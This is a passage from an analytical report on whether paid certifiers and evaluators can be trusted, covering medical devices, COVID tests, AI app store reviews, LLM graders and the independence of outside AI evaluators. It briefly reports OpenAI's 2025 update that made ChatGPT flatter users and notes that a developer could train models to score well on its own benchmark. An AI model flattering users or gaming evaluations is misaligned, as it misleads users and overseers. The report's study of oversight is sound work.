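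Something similar may have happened in the European sample. Devices that needed the FDA's strictest review typically reached the United States three years after Europe, while those on the easier route arrived a month later, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. More of a new device's faults will appear in whichever market gets it first, even if the assessors there are no more lenient. A maker might also drop its plans for the United States after a recall in Europe, which would leave a failed device in the EU-first group. The statistical adjustments account for some of these differences, but not for unrecorded ones.

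The two systems also had different legal standards for approval. Kramer and colleagues explain that a European certificate required evidence that the device worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA's strictest route was supposed to require clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. An honest notified body could therefore approve a device that the FDA would reject. One consultant examined seven devices that the FDA had rejected between 2002 and 2007 and found that five had European approval. He found no reports of safety problems with those five in France, Germany or the United Kingdom, though five devices are too few to be reassuring.

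Hwang and colleagues' result deserves more weight than the industry-funded one because it tracks individual devices and measures problems against the total number of devices studied. It suggests that Europe's system before the 2017 reform approved more devices that later caused problems. It does not show how much of the difference came from manufacturers paying notified bodies and how much from weaker evidence requirements.

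### Self-declared COVID-19 tests

During the pandemic, hundreds of rapid antigen tests went on sale in Europe. Makers of tests meant for professional use could apply the CE marking without outside assessment. Nearly all the makers stated in their instructions that their test detected more than 90% of infections confirmed by laboratory PCR.

The German health system paid only for tests on an official list. To get a test listed, its maker had to document that the maker's own studies met minimum criteria. The Paul Ehrlich Institute, a federal authority, then compared tests from the list with the help of other laboratories. *Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests* (Scheiblauer, Filomena et al., 2021) reports the results. Each test was run on the same 50 samples, which the laboratories had mixed from infected people's swabs. To pass, a test had to detect at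 least 75% of the 17 or 18 samples that contained the most virus and were therefore the easiest to detect. Of the 122 tests, 96 passed and 26 (21%) failed.

Chance cannot explain most of these failures. A test that detected 85% of such samples would miss the threshold about one time in ten, but 24 of the 26 scored below 60%. Two did not react to any sample. Scheiblauer and colleagues clarified in *Author's correction for Euro Surveill. 2021;26(44)* (2022) that another two reacted to every sample, including those without the virus.

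The makers did not necessarily lie, since a flattering study can mislead a maker as well as its customers. Scheiblauer and colleagues suggest that some had tried their product on only a few samples, or had selected samples with a lot of virus. At least two companies sold one test that passed and another that failed, so a bad test did not always come from a bad company.

The failure rate in the whole market may have been higher, because these makers had at least claimed to meet the German criteria. The laboratories also counted unclear results as positive, which favored the tests. However, the EU had not set a minimum sensitivity at the time. A test that missed the German threshold did not necessarily break EU law, so its CE marking was not always strictly a false approval.

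The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of tests assessed by notified bodies. It shows that self-declaration let many poor tests onto the market, but not how many of them an outside certifier would have stopped. The EU's newer regulation on laboratory diagnostics, which took effect in May 2022, puts such tests in the highest risk class. Tests in that class need a notified body's assessment and independent laboratory testing.

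### Competition between vehicle inspection stations

Comparing New York's emissions-testing stations avoids one problem with comparing Europe and the United States, because all the stations worked under the same law. The state also fixed the price of a test, so stations could not attract customers by charging less, but they could by being lenient. Bennett and colleagues calculate that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year, and their main findings support the theory that customers shop around for certifiers.

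Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, and the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase means that about one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

Several details suggest that fear of losing customers caused this. Nearby rivals made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around. Each rival had an effect of about 0.25 points for cars from before 2001, which mechanics could more easily pass by erasing stored fault codes, and close to zero for newer cars.

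Another 442 stations belonged to organisations such as police departments, universities and electricity companies, and tested only those organisations' own vehicles. They had no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. Among stations with no rival nearby, their pass rate was about 4 percentage points lower than that of stations open to the public. This may be because police cars wear out faster, but it also fits the theory that self-assessment can be stricter than paid outside assessment. An organisation that has to keep its vehicles running benefits from finding a fault, whereas a company that sells a product may lose a sale if it finds one.

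The study also helps answer a question the theory left open: whether a certifier's financial interest affects employees who do not share in the profit. Inspectors mostly earned an hourly wage, yet earlier research that Bennett and colleagues cite found that inspectors who moved to a new station adopted its pass rates. A salaried reviewer at an AI provider could likewise become more lenient without a bonus for approvals.

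The main weakness is that nobody retested the cars, so the researchers had to infer leniency from pass rates. Nearby competition also seems to explain only a small part of the problem. Older studies of tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed, which is more than a few extra competitors nearby could account for.

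### Privacy seals and adverse selection

New York requires cars to take the test, but many certificates are voluntary. This creates a further problem, adverse selection, in which the applicants with the most to hide are also the most eager to apply. A dubious website may gain a lot from a seal, while an honest, well-known one gains little because people already trust it.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 websites are untrustworthy. Half of these apply for a seal, as do 20% of the honest sites, which makes 15 bad applicants and 194 good ones. The certifier approves all the good applicants and rejects five of the 15 bad ones. Of the 204 sites that carry the seal, 10 (4.9%) are untrustworthy, compared with 20 (2.5%) of the 796 that do not. The certifier has screened out some bad sites, but customers would still be safer if they avoided sites with its seal. It would have to reject nine of the bad applicants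 to make the two groups equally trustworthy.

These invented figures are close to the real ones for TRUSTe, the best-known online privacy seal in the 2000s. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman used SiteAdvisor's safety ratings to examine more than 500,000 popular websites. He found that 5.4% of the sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after he adjusted for a site's popularity and basic type. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, he reports that it also held among complex commercial sites, which are a more natural comparison for companies that apply for a seal. He blames TRUSTe for issuing certificates without much verification.

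TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous. On average, 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and every certified site had to change something first. These claims may all be true without contradicting Edelman because, as the example shows, a certifier can turn applicants away and still certify a group that is worse than average. The 12% figure would be more informative if TRUSTe had said how many untrustworthy applicants it rejected.

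A better objection to Edelman's result is that TRUSTe certified how a site handled personal information, while SiteAdvisor rated its safety more generally. A site could keep its privacy promises and still be unsafe in some other way. The result is therefore stronger evidence that customers should not have treated the seal as a general sign of trustworthiness than it is that TRUSTe broke its own rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

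A voluntary AI safety label could lead to adverse selection, especially if the label was cheap and the check was superficial. This would not happen within a store that requires every app to carry the provider's badge, because developers there cannot opt out.

### Manufacturers that sponsor their own evaluations

Certifiers often rely on studies that the manufacturer has paid for. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) looks at how such studies turn out. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

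Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. Similarly, in the experiments on forensic experts and auditors, the paying side had the most influence where the rules left room for judgement. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

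Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard methodological checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means hiding from participants or researchers who gets which treatment. A notified body using such a checklist would therefore have missed the bias. A sponsor can influence the outcome in other ways, for example by comparing its product with a weak rival or by not publishing a disappointing study.

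Confounding could account for part of the difference. A company has good reason to fund a trial only when it expects its product to do well. If it is often right, sponsored studies will be more favourable even without bias. Cochrane nevertheless concludes that an industry bias exists. The weaker match between results and conclusions in sponsored studies supports this, because a better product would not explain conclusions that go beyond the data.

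### Where the studies agree

| Study | Sample | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | 849 European safety notices | Serious recalls a year | About 21 in both the EU and the US | No denominator |
| Hwang and colleagues | 309 new devices | Alerts and recalls | 27% if approved in the EU first, 14% if in the US first | Different devices and different laws |
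| Scheiblauer and colleagues | 122 antigen tests | Detection of samples with the most virus | 26 missed the threshold | No comparison group |
| Bennett and colleagues | 28 million vehicle tests | Pass rate | Up 0.09 points for each nearby rival | Nobody retested the cars |
| Edelman | Over 500,000 websites | Safety rating | 5.4% untrustworthy with a seal, 2.5% without | Ratings did not measure privacy |
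| Cochrane | 75 papers | Favourable results | 1.27 times as likely with a sponsor | Companies may sponsor the better products |

All these researchers except Davis and colleagues found reasons to discount an approval or a favourable result when the maker or customer had influence over the assessment, or when the check was light. Their studies have different weaknesses, so a single error is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But none of the studies isolates the effect of money, and the Gujarat experiment is better evidence that changing assessors' incentives changes their verdicts.

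As with the children's Alexa applications, most of the approved products in these studies seem to have been acceptable. Nearly three quarters of the EU-first devices had no alert or recall, and 79% of the antigen tests passed. Customers can therefore have good experiences with certified products for years without learning whether the certifier is strict.

Researchers needed information from outside the approval process to measure the difference: Hwang and colleagues' list of devices, the German laboratories' shared samples and SiteAdvisor's ratings. Comparing symptom checkers in the same way would require a public list of approved and rejected apps, a common set of test questions that developers had not seen, and reports of harm that went to someone besides the provider.

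## How AI providers' own assessments have held up

The large AI providers publish the rules that outside applications must meet to enter their stores. Researchers have tested many of the listed applications against those rules, and some also against medical standards.

### What providers check before they list an application

OpenAI opened its ChatGPT app directory to outside developers on 17 December 2025, which gave approved apps access to more than 800 million users, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI said apps that met its "quality and safety standards" were eligible. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers to verify their identity, publish a privacy policy, describe their product accurately and keep it suitable for users as young as 13.

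Many of these products connect ChatGPT to the developer's own server. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company may scan such a product automatically or review it manually. The developer supplies test questions and the expected answers. Common reasons for rejection are that reviewers could not log in, a test question gave the wrong result, or the product returned personal data its privacy policy did not mention. These checks can establish that a product works as described, but they would reveal bad advice about a symptom such as chest pain only if someone asked about it.

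After approving a product, OpenAI regularly rescans the product's list of functions and holds back new or changed ones until they pass automated checks. But the product's answers come from the developer's live server, and the developer can change them without another review if the format stays the same. A symptom checker could therefore give different medical advice the day after its approval.

Anthropic has a directory of connectors, which link its chatbot Claude to outside services, and labels them by how closely it has reviewed them. It automatically scans each submission for compliance with its policies and lists it as "Community" by default. Connectors that seem especially useful may receive a "Verified" checkmark after a slower review in which staff test every function. Anthropic tells users that the checkmark is not a security audit or a guarantee. Because Anthropic chooses connectors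 for the slower review by usefulness, a risky but unpopular one may never get it.

Microsoft blocks the publication of custom Copilot assistants that fail its checks for harmful, hostile, manipulative or copyright-infringing content. It gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to promote cities known for violent groups. These checks would not flag a symptom checker that had harmless instructions but poor medical knowledge.

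Google makes the boldest promise. *Scaling AI agents with Google Cloud Marketplace and Gemini Enterprise* (Sinha and Schulz, 2025), written by two Google Cloud employees, offers business customers "thousands of pre-vetted AI agents". The validation it describes mostly concerns whether an agent works with Google's Gemini products and can exchange messages with other agents, but a customer could easily take "pre-vetted" to mean more than that.

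The legal terms are much more cautious than the marketing. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, state that the company has not verified third-party apps and has no obligation to review them, and that people use them at their own risk. They also state that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Anthropic accepts no duty to monitor listed software and requires developers to cover any claims that arise from it. Such terms give fair warning to users who read them. In the approval inequality, they also reduce L, the provider's loss from a false approval, to the extent that courts uphold them.

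None of these providers issues anything as strong as the safety badge in the symptom checker example, and they usually profit less directly from the products they list. OpenAI does not currently let developers sell subscriptions or other digital goods through its directory, and Anthropic does not charge for listings. Both still gain from a large directory because it makes their chatbots more useful to paying customers. Google is closer to the example, since it handles sales for outside developers and offers to sell jointly with them.

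### Breaches of the rules in OpenAI's store

Most of the independent research concerns OpenAI's older GPT Store, which offers GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users have customised with their own instructions. Shen, Shen and colleagues collected 755,297 GPTs over eight months and identified 2,051, about 0.3%, that served forbidden purposes. A language model scored the GPTs and people reviewed the results, so the count probably leaves out GPTs whose purpose was well hidden.

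Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, got a far higher figure by questioning the chatbots. They used a program to send requests to 782 GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, and about 59% showed signs of breaking at least one OpenAI policy. The two results are compatible because few people build a GPT in order to break the rules, but many GPTs will break them when a user asks. The researchers traced most of the breaches to the underlying model rather than to the customisation, so OpenAI's reviewers would have had to find fault with OpenAI's own model to reject those GPTs.

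Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 medical GPTs in OpenAI's GPT store in January 2026 and tested 1,500 of them, the 1,000 most used plus 250 each from the middle and bottom of the ranking. They judged that 49.8% of those tested broke OpenAI's usage policies. The rate was 54.3% among the most used and 33.6% among the least used. Because the sample overrepresents the most used GPTs, the overall figure is probably too high for the store as a whole.

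That figure also depends on how one reads OpenAI's rules. Ogundoyin and colleagues found the policy on medical advice vague, so they wrote more specific criteria and had Google's Gemini model apply them to each GPT's name, description and suggested questions. They then used a statistical method to sort the scores into two groups and counted the worse group as non-compliant. Human reviewers checked a fifth of the verdicts and agreed with about nine in ten of those. But the reviewers used the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that OpenAI would have read its policy the same way.

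The same researchers tested medical accuracy by giving each GPT one case from a medical exam five times. Gemini again graded the answers, and about a quarter of the GPTs scored 0.8 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. A single case is weak evidence of a chatbot's accuracy. Five GPTs scored zero because they declined to give medical advice, though OpenAI's policy arguably requires them to decline.

Among the 1,000 most used GPTs, accuracy had almost no correlation with popularity or user reviews. This matters for the newer directory too, because OpenAI gives extra prominence to products with high user satisfaction, and patients who find a chatbot pleasant and quick often can't tell whether its answers are right.

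Privacy policies are a simpler test because anyone can click a link. OpenAI requires one from every GPT that uses an outside service but does not review the contents, according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). In that survey, the links for 92 of 109 outside services worked, and one of the others was a placeholder the developer had never replaced. Ogundoyin and colleagues found working links for 73 of the 108 medical GPTs that named an outside service. A program could check all these links in minutes, so difficulty can't explain why dead ones remained.

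Providers find it harder still to enforce their terms outside their own stores. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (2026) examined 45 open-source projects in areas that the AI Act treats as high-risk, and found that 25 appeared to breach the model provider's terms, for example by using the model in healthcare or finance. A ban on medical use can protect the provider in court even if developers still use the model to build symptom checkers.

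### Mental health apps

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports tests of five products run between January and April 2026. The organisation, an American non-profit that rates media for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford. Its researchers posed as children and teenagers in more than 3,100 exchanges covering 13 conditions, and the psychiatrists reviewed the transcripts.

They rated Wysa, a consumer app with more than six million users, an unacceptable risk. Wysa responded to signs of mania with enthusiasm and praised weight loss after a tester described symptoms of an eating disorder. When a tester mentioned suicide, it offered several replies, including "You misunderstood". Choosing that one ended the crisis procedure without a follow-up question.

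Wysa's credentials included dozens of peer-reviewed publications and a special designation from the FDA for its work with adults who have chronic pain and depression, but none of them covered teenagers in a crisis. The app stores' age ratings were no better a guide. Wysa's own terms set a minimum age of 13, but Apple's store rated the app as suitable from age 9 and Google's as suitable for everyone. Both stores base these ratings on the developer's own answers to a questionnaire.

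Two products that schools provide to their students, Sonar and Alongside, did much better. At Sonar, trained people write every message with suggestions from an AI. Alongside uses a chatbot that alerts school staff. When testers simulated a crisis, someone phoned the student's guardian within 15 minutes. Alongside still made a serious mistake, marking at least one mention of suicidal thoughts as "Risk Level: None". Common Sense Media credits human oversight, not better technology, for the difference. It also points out that consumer apps earn money when users keep coming back, even though good care should make people need the app less. Five products are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

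The tests also can't show how often real teenagers run into such failures, because the researchers wrote the conversations themselves and used a single account for most apps. They sent their preliminary findings to all five companies. One app, Youper, disappeared from both app stores shortly afterwards, and another, Earkick, had left Apple's store earlier that month. Neither company publicly explained why.

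Many mental health apps never face an official assessment. Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025) write in *MindBenchAI* that most have escaped regulation by declaring themselves wellness tools. Companies now do the same with chatbots, offering "therapy" on the front page and denying in the small print that they provide clinical services.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

AI products that count as medical devices go through an official review, but it may not include testing on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It linked 60 of them, about 6%, to 182 recalls, mostly for wrong diagnoses or measurements and for loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices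 had no published evidence of how they performed on real patients (clinical validation).

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through a route that requires the maker to show that the device is similar to an existing one, often without a clinical trial. The FDA does that review itself, so these recalls are stronger evidence that the requirements are weak than that assessors are influenced by who pays them. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investor pressure to launch early could explain this, but so could larger sales, since faults are more likely to be found in a widely used device.

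### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a vendor's figures failing an outside test predates chatbots. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, also sold them a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured as the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

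*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It raised an alert for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis.

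Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as a customer should before using it. That may explain some of the missed cases and false alarms, because a hospital can choose a different alert level, but changing that level doesn't change the 0.63. Epic's way of measuring probably explains more of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so the model could score well by flagging patients whom doctors were already treating.

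A later study at Michigan supports this explanation. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found an accuracy of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did no better than chance. This can happen without anyone lying. Epic chose the definition, the data and the measure, and each choice was defensible enough to stand until researchers with other data and no product to sell chose differently.

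When Epic overhauled the model in 2022, it adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The original version had been useful in at least one hospital, in Cleveland, where Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients. The alerts there also went to a pharmacist, and patients in the alert group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A hospital can therefore benefit from a mediocre model if its staff use the alerts well, but it has to test for itself whether it does.

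### HealthBench and what outsiders can check

OpenAI built HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, and scores its own models on it. The test consists of 5,000 conversations, for which 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and an answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum it could earn. For example, an answer about chest pain might earn 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and lose 6 for recommending painkillers. An answer that recommends both an ambulance and painkillers without asking about other symptoms would score (10 − 6) / 15, or 27%.

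When OpenAI released the test in May 2025, its own model o3 came first with 60%, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 with 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grades with those of doctors and found that they matched about as well as the doctors' grades matched one another.

Outsiders can check much of HealthBench because OpenAI published the conversations, the criteria and the grading code. Anyone who distrusts GPT-4.1 as the grader can have another company's model or doctors grade the same answers. HealthBench is therefore far more open than Epic's figures were, or than most notified bodies' files are.

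But publication doesn't reveal how OpenAI trained its models. A company that writes a test knows what kind of answer scores well, and can raise its score by training its models to answer that way without making them safer in other situations. Outsiders also can't tell from the score whether an app built on the model, with a developer's instructions added, would do as well.

The choice of cases matters too. Dwyer and colleagues object that few of the conversations concern mental health and that mostly non-specialists scored those. They are developing their own testing platform, so they have some interest in finding gaps, but anyone can verify this one by reading the published cases. Common Sense Media's results suggest the gap is important.

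### When a model grades applications built on itself

Checking thousands of applications by hand is expensive, so a provider is likely to have a model do much of it. If the provider uses its own model to grade applications built on that model, the grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and it may also miss errors that it would have made itself.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare summaries of news articles, including some the models had written themselves. GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to rate their own summaries higher, even where people judged the quality to be equal. The researchers then trained models to recognise their own writing, and the better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own summaries.

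A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with known correct answers to distinguish the two cases in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Much of the strong models' self-preference was justified. But strong models were more likely than weak ones to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Having models reason at length before judging reduced this tendency.

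In a store, self-preference would mostly harm developers who build on a rival's model, but shared errors are a greater danger to patients. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but the most accurate models made similar errors even across companies.

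A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a symptom checker gives 100 dangerous answers in a test, and the provider has two models grade them. Each grader on its own misses 20. If p is the share each one misses and r the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p at 0.2 and r at 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12 of the 100 answers.

| Of 100 dangerous answers | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.5) | Identical errors (r = 1) |
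|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders catch | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Only one catches | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Both miss | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Graders agree on | 68 | 84 | 100 |

When the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three times as many dangerous answers get past both as when their errors are independent. The graders also agree more often, so a provider that cites their agreement as proof of quality may be citing an effect of their correlated errors. Sending every disagreement to a doctor would not catch the 12 dangerous answers that both graders passed. The provider would also have to give doctors a random sample of the approved answers.

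Ogundoyin and colleagues had Gemini judge chatbots built on OpenAI's models. Using another company's model as the grader avoids the most obvious self-preference, but only partly solves the problem of shared errors. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which tested whether chatbots followed the policies of the organisations using them, found that estimated error rates varied with the family of the grading model and that even strong human annotators had difficulty judging the answers. Figures such as 49.8% are therefore less exact than they look.

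### What providers can see and outsiders cannot

Providers have information that no outside tester can get. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Common Sense Media's researchers could write realistic conversations, but they couldn't have learned how common the real ones were. OpenAI used the information to retrain its model with more than 170 clinicians, and reported far fewer bad responses afterwards. Outsiders cannot confirm the improvement on the same conversations, because only OpenAI has them.

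In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company responded quickly and began withdrawing the update three days later, but the release showed that its internal checks were weak. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, reports that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. No law required the company to publish this account, and without it nobody outside OpenAI would have known that the testers had raised a concern.

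## The independence of outside AI evaluators

An outside evaluator could have reported the testers' doubts about ChatGPT without waiting for OpenAI to publish them. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving such evaluators employee-like access to their training and testing. Evaluators who work inside a company are called embedded evaluators. Apollo is an evaluator, so it stands to gain from the commitment.

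Evaluators who work for a separate organisation can still have conflicts of interest, as the notified bodies show. They may depend on the company they evaluate for money, access or permission to publish, or hope to work there. Readers often can't tell which of these ties exist. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined published evaluations and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access.

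### Payment and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a research institute, released a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then, in an updated version of its paper, that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

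Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had kept Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems.

Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one tested in December, OpenAI had probably allowed the earlier model more computing time, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money influenced the benchmark. But OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, held most of the answers and announced its own score, and for the first six weeks readers knew of no reason to be skeptical.

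Other evaluators avoid taking payment from the companies they assess. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, took no money for its work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which allows them if Transluce discloses the payment.

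### Selection and access

An unpaid evaluator still needs the company to choose it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies have selected. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he gave METR as his example.

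A company's choice of evaluator can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would put the chance of a serious accident at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%, an average of 4%. A company that has read their earlier work can hire the one likely to say 1%, so the public hears the lowest estimate.

The company also decides what an evaluator may see, and for how long. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The image company Midjourney, for example, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model reproduced scenes from films, as he and Gary Marcus recount in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024).

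Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The article is polemical, but the distinction is sound, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator after a bad report.

For a group whose research depends on seeing unreleased models, another invitation from the company may be worth more than any payment.

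### Staff and donors

People move between AI companies and evaluators in both directions. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. Another evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while taking part in METR's assessment of the company. SE Gyges quotes METR's warning that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

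Banning moves between AI companies and outside evaluators would deprive the evaluators of expertise, because many of the people who know how advanced models are built learned it at the companies. A waiting period between jobs would lose less expertise than a ban.

Donations create a less direct tie. Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. If those donors hold shares in their employers, a report that hurt the company could also reduce their next donation. The figures count only people who worked for a company when they gave, so they exclude any gifts from former employees and investors. Transluce published these figures itself, which few certifiers in any field have done.

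The problem extends beyond one organisation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities that fund many of the evaluators. Much of this money comes from effective altruism, a movement that treats catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. This funding could therefore bias evaluators in either direction. A donor with shares in Anthropic may prefer favourable findings about the company, but an organisation that raises money to study catastrophic risk has a reason to find evidence of it.

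### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve evaluation and research organisations, which Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist for independent evaluations. Its members thus wrote the rules by which others can judge their own independence. Several clauses deal with conflicts of interest:

| Clause | What it asks of the evaluation | What it leaves open |
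|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The company under evaluation had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by a competitor |
| 2.3 | The evaluator publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it | Much of the policy's content |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts | Whether anyone has to step aside |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses equity stakes, including a competitor's | Whether such stakes are acceptable |
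| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether its staff also work for the company or a direct competitor | Past jobs, past consulting and job offers |

Clause 2.2 prohibits an arrangement, while the other clauses mostly require evaluators to tell readers about their ties. Transluce's policy goes further and bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. The ban also covers interests held through a spouse, partner or dependant.

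The AI Evaluator Forum set stricter conditions for embedded evaluators in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026). It asks AI companies to use evaluators that they neither own nor govern, and with which they have no other significant business. Payment must not depend on the findings, and evaluators must keep full editorial control.

In late November, researcher Joe Bak-Coleman questioned whether the Forum's own members were independent enough to meet its demand. People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. On 3 December he published a second article arguing that AEF-1 was full of loopholes.

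Bak-Coleman's best example is clause 2.4(5), which covers only simultaneous employment. METR could truthfully answer "No" despite its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. Scientific journals also ask about the recent past. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He also objects that AEF-1's checklist would miss shares that an evaluator had given to a sister, that nothing in the standard stops the hope of future access from influencing a report, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

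Bak-Coleman's example of a competitor's influence is less convincing. OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. As he acknowledges, the announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Medical guideline panels are stricter. The American Heart Association, for example, lets a member with ties to a competitor join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

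The job talks also provide a partial defence of METR, because Bak-Coleman learned of them from METR's own report, which disclosed them even though the specific question did not cover them. Still, readers can't tell how much a conflict affected a verdict, and a more careful rule would keep anyone with such a conflict off the assessment.

Some evaluators had already accepted part of this criticism. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. Several of its authors work for METR, Transluce or Apollo, though not every author endorses every claim. AEF-1 could adopt both recommendations without changing who pays for evaluations.

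### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

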